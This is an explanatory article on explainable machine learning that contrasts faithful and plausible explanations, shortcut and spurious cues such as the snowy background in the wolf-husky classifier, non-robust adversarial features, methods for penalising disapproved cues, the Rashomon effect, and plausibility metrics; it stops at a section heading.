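# How people judge machine explanations that are accurate but humanly irrelevant

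## Faithful, plausible and irrelevant: what the terms mean

A machine learning model is a computer program that makes predictions from patterns in past examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Lenders use such models to score applicants, and doctors use them to read scans. The patterns are often too complicated to follow, so researchers have devised ways of explaining a prediction by naming the information it was based on. Some of these explanations are accurate but still sound wrong, because a model may predict well from something that no person would offer as a reason, and an accurate explanation has to include it. Computer scientists, psychologists and lawyers have all studied how people judge such explanations.

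In the best-known example, from *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) to find out whether people would spot the fault. The classifier had to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. The researchers hand-picked the 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour or pose. It labelled one husky standing in snow a wolf, and the explanation for that mistake showed the snowy background as the basis for the prediction.

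A *cue* (usually called a "feature" in the technical literature) is a piece of input information that a model uses to make its prediction, such as a patch of an image, a word in a letter or an applicant's income. A *feature attribution* is an explanation that gives each cue a score for its influence on one prediction. For an image, researchers often draw the scores for its regions as a heat map, called a *saliency map*. You can't tell from a model's accuracy which cues it uses. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that separates zebras from salmon, which could be using stripes and gills or, just as easily, savannas and rivers.

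Ribeiro and colleagues made their explanation with LIME, a method that needs nothing from the model except its outputs. LIME first divides the photograph into patches of similar pixels and produces many altered copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out. It runs the model on every copy and records the probability of "wolf". Then it fits a simple weighted sum to those probabilities, choosing the patch weights *w* that minimise

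Σ π(z) · (f(z) − w·z′)²

Here f(z) is the model's output for the altered copy z, z′ is a string of ones and zeros showing which patches remain in the copy, and π(z) shrinks as the copy differs more from the original. The weights are the attribution scores. Limiting the number of patches with nonzero weights keeps the explanation short enough to read.

The result is an estimate and can be inaccurate. *LIMEtree* (2020) re-examines a husky photograph explained in this way and identifies a problem with the greying-out step, which fills each removed patch with its average colour. Snow filled in this way becomes an off-white mosaic that still looks like snow, so the model may hardly react to the "removal", making the score for snow unreliable. For the deliberately bad classifier, the behaviour on the 60 test photographs gives separate evidence that snow mattered, but most users of an explanation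 have no such check.

### Two ways for an explanation to be good

Whether an explanation is right about the model is separate from whether it convinces anyone. Most of the field now uses the names that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give these two properties in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model relied on. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to a person, which usually depends on how well it fits what the person already believes. Other writers call plausibility "persuasiveness" or "alignment".

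| | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | A model predicts flu from sneezing and headache, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache. | A model calls a husky a wolf because of snow, and the explanation shows the snow. **(The subject here.)** |
| **Unfaithful** | A second program, trained on explanations that people wrote, produces a sensible paragraph that does not match what the model did. | A heat map highlights random punctuation marks that played no part in the prediction. |

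The flu example comes from Ribeiro and colleagues, and both entries in the bottom row adapt examples from Jacovi and Goldberg. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in a courtroom, where a judge who reads a forecast of reoffending may mistake a nice-sounding account for the model's real grounds. They also say that nobody can judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because a person who already understood the model would not need one. A heat map shows which parts of the input supposedly mattered, and researchers can test it on the model, for instance by erasing those parts and seeing whether the answer changes. No explanation passes every such test, because every explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

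An explanation that is faithful but implausible can make people doubt a sound prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, studied text models built in two stages, where a selector picks out some words and a predictor sees only those words. By the usual standard the selected words are a faithful explanation, because nothing else reached the predictor. But the selector could pass its answer along in a code, say by picking commas for one category and full stops for another. To test for this, they trained a separate classifier on only the punctuation counts, capital letters and length of the selected text. For one model of film reviews, it guessed the model's decision 57.8% of the time, against 51.2% when it had the same counts from the whole review. The gap is small, and they say it does not prove that the predictor uses the code.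 Their worry about the reader holds either way, because someone who sees highlighted commas will start to doubt the prediction even if the model had sound grounds for it.

### Inscrutable and nonintuitive models

*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) separates two problems that people conflate when they complain that a model "makes no sense". One is that the model is *inscrutable*, meaning that its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that a person cannot follow them. Relationships that bend, reverse direction or jump contribute to this, as does a large number of variables. In practice, a person cannot work out in their head what an inscrutable model would do with a new input. Researchers call the opposite quality *simulatability* and measure it by how well a person can predict the model's output after seeing its explanations.

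A rule is *nonintuitive* when it is readable but no one can see the reason behind it. Selbst and Barocas borrow an example from the law professor Paul Ohm, who imagined marketers using the fruit people eat at breakfast to choose which shoes to advertise to them. They also cite a real credit-scoring system that a legal scholar described in 1980. Applicants received 39 points if they had lived at their address for less than six months, 30 if they had lived there for between six months and a year and five months, and 27 for between a year and a half and three years and five months. The score stayed below 39 until seven and a half years. Selbst and Barocas present this as a case of complexity, but every line is readable, and nothing in the system suggests why a newcomer should be a better risk than someone who has been settled for two years.

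Selbst and Barocas use "nonintuitive" for a relationship about which people have no intuition either way. They distinguish it from "unintuitive", which to them suggests a result that people would not expect but would easily understand once someone explained it, and from "counterintuitive", which suggests the opposite of what people expect. A faithful explanation can at least partly address inscrutability by showing which cues the model used. It does nothing about nonintuitiveness, and may well be what reveals the odd rule. Selbst and Barocas look to documentation of how developers built the model to address that problem.

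They apply the same distinction to a common objection, that machine learning rests on "mere correlation". They argue that critics often object only to correlations that lack a familiar causal story. People accept past payment history as a basis for credit without asking for proof of a mechanism, even though the familiar story may be false. Restricting a model to causes would not satisfy these critics either, because careful experiments can reveal causal relationships as elaborate and unexpected as anything found in historical data.

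The wolf example is popular because intuition helps so much with it. According to Selbst and Barocas, people can recognise the cue as snow, they know at once that snow is not part of being a wolf, and they can tell a story about how the error arose, since wolves tend to live where it snows. The story can be convincing without being true. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal had been in the snow until they looked it up, and they suspected that the reversed version would have been just as compelling. Rizzo and colleagues did print it reversed, with a model that recognises huskies by the snowy setting.

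Most odd cues are harder to explain. Selbst and Barocas imagine a model of pneumonia risk that gives weight to a diagnosis of skin cancer. A doctor would be wrong to dismiss the link as an accident of the data, but would also be unable to explain it.

### Shortcuts, stable proxies and imperceptible signals

Cues that people find irrelevant differ in how a model that relies on them behaves on new data, and in whether people can name them. The sensible response to a cue depends on both.

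A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts well in the data at hand but fails when conditions change. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with a toy problem in which they trained a small network to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training set, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new drawings with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in other positions, because it had learned location and ignored shape. Either cue was enough to classify the training drawings, so nothing in them indicated which one the researchers intended. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, and only a test under such a shift exposes a shortcut.

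Ribeiro and colleagues found a shortcut in a classifier that distinguished messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. It scored 94% on held-out messages from the same collection, partly because it used the word "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, almost always in those about atheism. On websites about the same two subjects, it scored 57.3%, not far above chance. People are therefore right to be suspicious when a model relies on a shortcut, and the developer should remove the cue or collect better data.

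A *stable proxy* is a cue that keeps predicting an outcome in new data despite having no evident causal link to it. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives an example from nature. The brightness of the night and the range of the tide rise and fall together because both depend on the moon. Neither affects the other, but a model might predict tides from moonlight reasonably well, and there is no reason to expect the relationship to end.

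Commercial examples are less clear. DutchNews.nl's *If you live at 83A, your insurance might be more expensive* (2015) reports that the Dutch consumers' association compared 31 insurers and found three that set premiums partly by the letter after a house number. A man in The Hague at number 83A paid €105 more for the same car insurance than his neighbour at number 83. One insurer declined to give its reasons, citing competition. Another told the association that premiums differ in a street with different sorts of housing, which suggests that the letter may stand in for the type of building. Without the insurers' claims data, outsiders cannot tell whether the letter is a stable proxy or a quirk of old records. Even if it is stable, showing that it predicts claims will not settle the argument, because the customer objects to being charged on such a basis at all.

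An *imperceptible signal* is a predictive pattern that people cannot see or name. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues isolated such patterns in ordinary photographs in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They gave each training image a new label at random, then altered the image too slightly for a person to notice but enough for a standard model to assign it that label. An image labelled "cat" might therefore still look like a dog to people. A new model trained on these images scored 63.3% on normal, correctly labelled photographs from a standard ten-category set, where chance is 10% and normal training gives 95.3%. The invisible patterns therefore carried real information about the categories. Ilyas and colleagues write that, to a classifier, a tail or a pair of ears is "no more natural" than any other equally predictive cue.

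*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) limits the finding somewhat by showing that some tiny alterations that fool a model exploit blind spots specific to that model and involve no predictive pattern. The 63.3% result still stands. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that no explanation can be both faithful and meaningful to people as long as models rely on such predictive patterns.

Ophthalmologists cannot tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina at better than chance, according to psychophysical evidence cited in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, but models can. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, clinicians with no coding experience trained a model on 84,743 photographs. Given one photograph from each sex, it ranked the pair correctly 93% of the time,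 and it correctly classified 78.6% of 252 photographs from a separate eye centre. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* notes that heat maps have not revealed what such models detect. This leaves a person with nothing to approve or reject, so they can only test the model on outside data and look for the pattern.

The categories can overlap. "Imperceptible" describes whether people can see a cue, while "shortcut" and "stable proxy" describe whether it keeps predicting well later, so an imperceptible signal may turn out to be either. Geirhos and colleagues count some nearly invisible image patterns as shortcuts.

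### Irrelevant in whose eyes

"Irrelevant" in all of this means irrelevant in people's eyes, and that leaves open whether people are right. Researchers themselves do not agree on a standard. Bell and Wang examined 287 machine learning papers about "spurious" correlations, a word that in statistics means non-causal, and found only 12 that used it in that sense. In 126 papers the complaint was that the correlation would not hold in new data, and in 104 that it had no relevance to the task. Researchers objected in 80 papers that it could do harm and in 53 that a human would not use it. (One paper can fall under several headings.)

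These complaints do not always apply together. Moonlight does not cause tides, but it would still predict them in new data. Human practice is also a doubtful standard because, as Geirhos and colleagues point out, the aim in medicine may be to do better than people. Selbst and Barocas add that intuition leads people to reject valid models that look unfamiliar and to accept false findings that fit their expectations.

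*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) raises the question of whether people would use the patterns that machines use but people cannot see, if they could learn to recognise them. They probably would use patterns that indicate a person's sex in retinal photographs. It is harder to say whether they would use a pattern that predicts "cat" but vanishes when the image is altered too slightly for anyone to notice.

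## Why a cue that seems irrelevant can reduce error, and what removing it costs

Nothing in ordinary training separates the cues that people would accept as reasons from the cues they would reject. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers to make its errors on past examples as small as possible, and any cue that tends to accompany the right answer can help with that, whether or not it has anything to do with the cause. Ilyas and colleagues put this in mathematical form for the simplest case, in which the right answer y is either +1 or −1. A cue is then a function f(x) that turns an input x into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. They call the cue useful if

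E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero

where E stands for the average over the data. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which measures error, and giving weight to any useful cue reduces it further. In this framework, usefulness is the only thing that distinguishes one cue from another.

### Snow against anatomy

In an invented version of the wolf and husky problem, an irrelevant cue predicts the class better than a relevant one. Suppose half the photographs show wolves and half show huskies. Snow lies on the ground in 90% of the wolf photographs and 10% of the husky photographs, so it agrees with the class 90% of the time. The animal's visible anatomy gives the right answer in only 85% of photographs, because some animals are half hidden or facing away. Snow and anatomy are independent given the class, so a wolf in snow is no more likely to look like a wolf than a wolf on grass.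 By the formula above, the usefulness of snow is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and that of anatomy is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7.

Out of 1,000 photographs, the two cues then do the following:

| | Anatomy right | Anatomy wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Snow right** | 765 | 135 |
| **Snow wrong** | 85 | 15 |

Because the cues are independent within each class, a model can combine them by multiplying their likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is how many times more often a piece of evidence appears with one class than with the other. In favour of a wolf, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 for snow and 0.85 / 0.15, or about 5.7, for wolf-like anatomy. The odds that a wolf-like animal in snow is a wolf are therefore 51 to 1. For a husky-like animal in snow, the cues conflict, and the odds that it is a wolf are 9 / 5.7, or about 1.6 to 1.

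The best model therefore labels a husky-like animal in snow "wolf". That label is wrong for 39% of these animals, but going by anatomy would be wrong for 61%. The same holds for wolf-like animals on bare ground, with the classes swapped. Using the snow cue whenever it disagrees with anatomy cuts the overall error from 15% to 10%.

The model's answer always matches the snow cue. The animal's anatomy affects only the model's confidence, which is 98% when the two cues agree and 61% when they conflict. An accurate explanation would list snow first, but the model would still make fewer errors than one that used only anatomy.

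If the model is used on new photographs where snow agrees with the class in a share *q* of cases, its accuracy becomes *q*. The cue helps only while *q* is above 85%, the accuracy of anatomy alone. At 50% the model does no better than guessing, and if most of the new huskies are sled dogs and most of the new wolves live in zoos, it will do worse. If snow is uninformative in a share *s* of the new photographs and works as before in the rest, accuracy is 0.9 − 0.4*s*, which falls below that of anatomy alone once *s* passes one in eight.

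Anatomy is a deliberately weak cue in this example. If it were right 95% of the time, its likelihood ratio would be 19, and the best model would follow anatomy whenever it conflicted with snow. But real anatomical evidence varies in clarity, so snow could still decide how the model classifies a blurred animal in the distance. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that regression models with many inputs face a related trade-off between low reliance on a spurious cue and low error on data of the same kind. Using the cue can therefore improve performance as long as conditions stay the same.

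### Cues that people cannot see

Cues that people can't see, unlike snow, can also reduce error. Ilyas and colleagues trained a model on mislabelled photographs with invisible alterations, and it scored 63.3% on normal photographs. They call such cues *non-robust* because a tiny, well-chosen change to the image can reverse them. A robust cue stays useful under even the worst such change, but it may not be a sensible one. Snow, for example, is robust because no faint adjustment of the pixels will turn a snowfield into grass.

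The 63.3% result may have another explanation, which the researcher Gabriel Goh investigated. Altering a dog photograph until a model classifies it as a cat might also make the dog very slightly more catlike in ways people could recognise. When the new labels are assigned at random, even a small visible trace would correlate with the new label, and a model might learn from it. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had designed a second version of the experiment to rule this out.

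In that version, they shifted every label by a fixed rule, so that all the cats, for example, received the label of one other category. They then altered each image, again too slightly for people to notice, until a standard model gave it the new label. The visible cues in the training set now consistently matched the wrong category, so a model that learned them would give the shifted label to every normal photograph. The new model nevertheless scored 43.7% on the ten-category set, where chance is 10%. On a restricted version of ImageNet, a larger photograph collection, models scored 87.9% after training with random labels and 64.4% after training with shifted labels, compared with 96.6% after normal training. So the models relied heavily on the invisible cues even when visible ones also predicted the training labels.

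Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment. They rebuilt the training photographs to keep mainly the cues used by a model they had trained to withstand small alterations. Ordinary training on these filtered photographs produced an accurate model that was much harder to fool. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* repeated the experiment with a stronger attack, and the model trained on filtered photographs classified only 2.0% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 61.6% for a model trained directly to resist attacks. The paper's measurements indicated that fragile cues remained in the filtered photographs.

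These results mean that making an explanation look tidier can also make it less faithful to the model. For example, a developer might constrain a saliency map to favour smooth, compact regions, so that it highlights a cat's ears and face. If the model also relies on faint patterns in the fur or background, the map leaves out part of what the prediction is based on. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that developers who want explanations to be both sensible and faithful have to change what the model learns.

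### Disagreement over the invisible cues

Critics have disputed the conclusions drawn from the mislabelled photographs. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built alterations that pushed one model towards a false label while holding ten other models to the true one. These alterations fooled a freshly trained model only 1.7% of the time, compared with 82.5% for ordinary alterations aimed at one model. When Nakkiran repeated the shifted-label experiment with them, the new model scored 2.8% on normally labelled photographs, compared with 33.2% with ordinary alterations. Engstrom and colleagues accept that some alterations exploit weaknesses found in only one model, and say they never claimed otherwise. Their argument depends only on some alterations carrying predictive patterns.

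*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a model trained on unaltered but completely mislabelled images can still learn to classify normal photographs. Engstrom and colleagues explain how this could work. A moderately accurate model that associates green backgrounds with frogs will label a horse on grass "frog". A second model trained on such mistakes will learn to associate green with frogs, and will then classify many real frogs correctly. They regard this as the same process as in their own experiment. But the green background is as visible as the snow, so learning from wrong labels is not in itself evidence of invisible cues.

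Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) pose a more serious challenge in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They reasoned that an informative cue should be useful under different methods of training, including methods that learn from images without labels. They trained models on images containing only robust cues or only non-robust cues, and divided each model's accuracy by that of a model trained in the same way on the original images. On a set of small ImageNet pictures, the ratio for non-robust cues was 0.645 with ordinary labelled training, but only 0.141 when the model learned by removing noise from images and 0.074 when it learned by matching different versions of the same image. The ratios for robust cues were 0.880, 0.861 and 0.775. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust cues are more like shortcuts tied to one method of training. This weakens the idea that the cues describe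 something deep about cats and dogs, but it does not contradict the finding that ordinary classifiers use them and gain accuracy by doing so.

The cues may also be more familiar than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, and are entangled with the larger shapes. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, place the cause inside the network, in *superposition*, where a network represents more cues than it has dimensions, so the cues overlap. Small changes to many unrelated cues can then add up to a large change in the one that matters. In small artificial networks, they found that more superposition made a network easier to fool, and that training it to resist attacks reduced superposition. In a real image network,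 they could test only whether resistance reduced superposition, and had to measure superposition indirectly. They write that there is still no consensus on the mechanism.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to reconcile the two accounts. In an artificial network with 100 cues, Elimadi made 70 fragile by making them thirty times fainter than the rest. Training against attacks made the network drop exactly those 70, which left fewer cues to pack in and so reduced the overlap. Because the fragility was built in, the experiment shows only that the accounts are compatible. Whether the same thing happens with real photographs is an open question.

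### How a model settles on a shortcut

Geirhos and colleagues describe the general process that produces cases like snow. In their example, a network trained on drawings of stars and moons learned to classify them by position instead of shape. At least three rules gave the right answers on those drawings: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Which rule a model learns depends on its built-in tendencies, which researchers call its *inductive bias*. A convolutional network, which looks for the same pattern everywhere in an image, could not have learned the position rule.

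Shortcuts can come from the data or from the task. Real objects usually appear in typical surroundings, so models trained on ordinary photographs can fail to recognise a cow on a beach, and one model described an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. Collecting more photographs of the same kind does not help, since most of the extra cows will also be on grass. The task contributes because it only requires the model to tell categories apart, not to represent what a cow or a cat is. Standard networks classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant, because texture alone is usually enough to identify the category.

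Animals do this as well. Geirhos and colleagues recount an experiment in which rats seemed to navigate a maze by telling apart very similar colours, despite their poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for odour.

In the snow example, the model relies on the shortcut because it is more accurate than anatomy. Researchers more often study problems where the proper cue is perfectly accurate but harder to learn. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) treats this as one of the standard cases. In such problems, a model may rely on the background just because it learns to use it sooner. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves for one simple problem that the shortcut dominates when its correlation with the answer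 is at its maximum.

Removing the shortcut doesn't reduce accuracy if the model is made to learn a perfect cue instead. But if the proper cue is weaker than the shortcut, accuracy falls for as long as conditions stay the same. In the snow example, it falls by five percentage points.

### Penalising a disapproved cue

An applicant's income occupies its own column in a table, and a developer can delete it. Snow is spread over thousands of pixels that show something else in the next photograph. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, therefore changed the training objective. A person marks the parts of each input that should not matter, and training then minimises

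L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙ_d · ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is the ordinary penalty for wrong answers, where yₙₖ is 1 if example n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the model gives that class. In the second term, Aₙ_d is 1 if the person marked part d of example n as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The derivative beside it measures how much the model's output would change if that part changed slightly, so the term grows when the model is sensitive to a part marked irrelevant. The last term keeps the model's internal numbers θ small, and the two λs set how heavily each penalty counts. Ross and colleagues recommend choosing λ₁ so that the penalties for wrong answers and wrong reasons are of similar size. If λ₁ is much larger than that, the model stops learning the task and guesses.

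They tested the method on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. In training, the shade of the square depended on the digit, and in testing it was random. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training and 55% in testing. With the squares marked as irrelevant, the network matched the 96% test accuracy it achieved on digits without squares. The digit itself was a good enough cue, so the network lost no test accuracy by ignoring the square.

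Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, applied a modified version to detecting disease in discs cut from sugar beet leaves. Their network used images that record many wavelengths of light and was right 99% of the time, which seemed implausibly high. Saliency maps showed that it identified diseased samples from the nutrient gel around the leaf, which reflected light differently in the dishes that held infected leaves. A plant biologist judged that the background was never a valid reason for a diagnosis, and the researchers retrained the network with a penalty for using the background.

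After retraining, the network's accuracy on the original kind of image fell from 99% to 95%. To measure what the network had gained, the researchers replaced the background in the test images with uniform values. When they used the average colour of the whole image, the original network scored 50%, no better than guessing, and the retrained one scored 82%. When they used the average colour of the background, the original network scored 81% and the retrained one 87%. The researchers had no images free of the problem, so these altered images are only a stand-in for new conditions.

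Other results in the same work were less clear-cut. On ordinary colour images of the leaves, the penalty lowered accuracy from 89% to 87% and never fully stopped the network from using the background. In a collection of everyday photographs, where pictures of horses had a text tag in the corner, a penalty on the tag lowered accuracy from 78% to 73%.

Schramowski and colleagues also tried a method that needs no access to the model's internals. They copied a training image, replaced the disapproved part with random values, kept the label, and added the copy to the training set. On pictures of clothing with misleading corner patches, adding one such copy per image raised test accuracy from 48% to 82%, while training accuracy fell from 97% to 93%.

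All of these methods depend on someone knowing what to forbid. People can't mark a pattern they can't see, and Ross and colleagues note that marking irrelevant parts is hard whenever single inputs, such as pixels, mean little to people. Someone may also mistakenly penalize a stable proxy, which removes real information. Using medical knowledge to limit the rules a program may learn carries the same risk. Ross and colleagues chose a soft penalty over deletion partly because human markings can be imprecise.

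### What newer removal methods cost

These experiments used small networks, but the problem has persisted in larger ones. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) describes reliance on spurious cues as common across machine learning benchmarks, and warns that a high average can hide very low accuracy for some groups. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected errors that such cues caused in a vision-language model, selected 194 cases, and generated 3,880 artificial images to check that the suspected cue was responsible.

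The trade-off in the snow example also appears in *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), which studies models that learn which of two answers people prefer. In the training data, some features predicted the preferred answer without making it better. To reduce reliance on these features, the method adds pairs of answers that count as ties. This lowered accuracy from 86.0% to 84.2% on data like the training data, but raised it from 71.0% to 81.1% on data where the features did not help predict the preferred answer. By these figures, the corrected model is more accurate overall once about 15% of cases are of the second kind. With 100 well-chosen ties, accuracy on the second kind of data reached 80.2%, which took 300 ties without selection.

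Removing a cue can also do harm that average accuracy doesn't show. In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) analysed linear models with more parameters than training examples. They found that removing a spurious cue can reduce accuracy even in balanced data, where the cue occurs equally often with each answer. The loss can fall more heavily on some groups than on others, and removal can make the model depend more on a different spurious cue. More complex models showed similar effects in experiments on detecting abusive comments and classifying photographs of faces. Khani and Liang avoided the loss of overall accuracy by training the model partly on its own predictions.

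Newer methods try to break the link between a cue and the answer without erasing the model's knowledge of the cue. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) does this while developers adapt an existing model to a new task, and reports better results than earlier methods. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) changes one internal number in a finished model. It calls spuriousness subjective and argues that some of these cues may help a model generalise, so developers should be able to choose how far to suppress each one.

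There may be no practical way to find the stable cues automatically. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) studies data from several environments, in which a few cues keep the same relation to the answer everywhere and many others nearly do. One of its tests hides four stable cues among 20. A program can check all 4,845 possible sets of four, but with 200 cues there would be about 65 million, and the number grows much faster if more of the cues are stable. The paper also compares faster methods that avoid this exhaustive search, and it includes the nearly stable cues to test how much data those methods need.

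### When a sensible model costs nothing

The computer scientists Cynthia Rudin and Lesia Semenova are more optimistic. They argue that for many problems, a large number of different models are about equally accurate, so people can choose one that makes sense to them without giving up accuracy. The statistician Leo Breiman named this multiplicity of models the *Rashomon effect*, after a Japanese film in which several people give different accounts of the same killing. The *Rashomon set* is the set of models whose error is within a small margin of the best model's.

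Models with similar accuracy can rely on different cues. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with credit records from FICO, the American credit-scoring company. Four types of model predicted whether borrowers would default, with accuracies between 72.3% and 73.8%. To see how much each model relied on a cue, the researchers shuffled its values among the borrowers and measured the increase in the loss. Shuffling an outside risk score increased the loss by 18% for a model built from many decision trees, but by only 2% for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. Shuffling the share of available credit already in use increased the loss by 3% for the trees and 23% for logistic regression. A borrower who was refused a loan could therefore receive quite different reasons, all faithful, depending on which model the lender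 used.

Some of the models in such a set are simple. On the same records, a decision tree with only seven end points was about 72% accurate. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) first gave a theoretical reason to expect this. It treats possible models as points in a space, with similar models close together. If the accurate models fill a large region, and every complicated model has a simple one nearby, the region must contain simple models too. Semenova and colleagues argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) that such regions arise from noise, meaning outcomes that the available information cannot fully determine. Noise makes complicated models more likely to fit chance patterns in the training data, so analysts restrict themselves to simpler kinds of model, and a larger fraction of those turn out to be about equally good. In calculations on 19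 datasets, the fraction of good models shrank as the models under consideration became more complex.

A readable model can also help people improve the data. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, recalls trying to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York from records dating back to the 1880s. Complicated methods did no better than a simple statistical model. Power engineers could read the simple model, and their comments helped Rudin's team find faults in the data and refine the question, which made the predictions more accurate.

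Ross and colleagues had found something similar with a method that can train a model, penalise the cues it used most, train another, and repeat, so that an expert can choose among the results. On the digits with grey squares, the second model already ignored the squares, although no one had marked them. On an artificial set of coloured grids with exactly two workable rules, the first two models each learned one rule and the third did no better than chance.

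That third model shows the limit of the argument. Using a sensible model loses no accuracy only if acceptable cues carry the same information as the odd one. In the snow example they do not. The best model that ignores snow is 85% accurate, so every model within four points of the best uses snow. The outcomes in that example are noisy, so noise alone does not guarantee a sensible model that is about as accurate.

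Many problems have no noise. Rudin points out that a picture of a chair always contains a chair, and that this is why complex networks dominate computer vision and language. The Rashomon effect may be weaker in such problems. The argument is therefore strongest for tables of records about loans, health or crime, and weakest for image recognition, where the best-known examples of odd cues come from, including the wolf in the snow.

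The theory also promises simple models, but a simple model can still be implausible. A tree with seven end points is easy to read, yet one of its branches may depend on something that no one can explain, like the points for length of residence in the 1980 credit-scoring system. Finding a model that is both simple and plausible to people takes a search. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that listing every model in a Rashomon set is generally intractable, although programs can sample the set or search it for a desired property. For small trees and scoring tables, Rudin and colleagues report that existing programs can handle most datasets of reasonable size in minutes.

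Accuracy is also an average over the test data, so equal scores don't show how two models will compare when conditions change. A model that uses snow and one that uses anatomy could score the same today and differ widely next year. Models in the same Rashomon set can disagree about individual cases, so a lender that switches to a more sensible model without losing accuracy may still refuse some people whom the old model would have accepted.

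## How the quality of an explanation is measured

A lender with several equally accurate models may want the one whose explanations make the most sense. Accuracy scores can't distinguish between these models, so researchers also score the explanations. They compare an explanation with the reasons people would give, check whether it reflects how the model works, or test whether it helps someone do a task.

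*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets separate requirements for accuracy and understandability. Its "explanation accuracy" principle, which corresponds to faithfulness, requires that an explanation correctly reflect how the system reached its output. Its "meaningful" principle requires that the intended audience can understand the explanation. This is not quite the same as plausibility, because someone can understand that a model used the snow and still think it a bad reason.

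### Agreement with human reasons

To measure plausibility, researchers usually start by asking people to mark the words in a text that justify an answer. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) brings together seven collections of texts marked this way, including film reviews, reports of medical trials and factual claims to check. A program then compares the marked words, called the *human rationale*, with the words that the explanation cites.

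*Precision* is the share of the cited words that people also marked. *Recall* is the share of the marked words that the explanation cites. Token F1 combines them, a token being a word or part of a word:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score is high only when both precision and recall are high. *Intersection over union* (IOU) compares whole passages by dividing the number of words they share by the number that appear in either. DeYoung and colleagues count a cited passage as a match if its IOU with a marked passage is above 0.5, so a passage can still match with an extra word at the edge. Some methods score every word instead of selecting a few. For those, DeYoung and colleagues use the area under the precision-recall curve, which is larger when the marked words rank near the top.

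The human markings are an imperfect standard. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 on the six collections for which DeYoung and colleagues report it. Annotators also tend to stop once they have marked enough to justify the answer, so an explanation can lose points for citing good evidence that nobody marked.

Researchers can instead show people the explanation and ask how reasonable it is. This costs more, but it lets people accept a reason they would not have thought of. Both methods measure plausibility, which is a widely used criterion. Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, cite a review of papers that introduced new methods for explainable AI ("XAI") between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 with a quantitative evaluation, 68 used plausibility, more than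 used any of the other eleven criteria.

### Erasing the cited words

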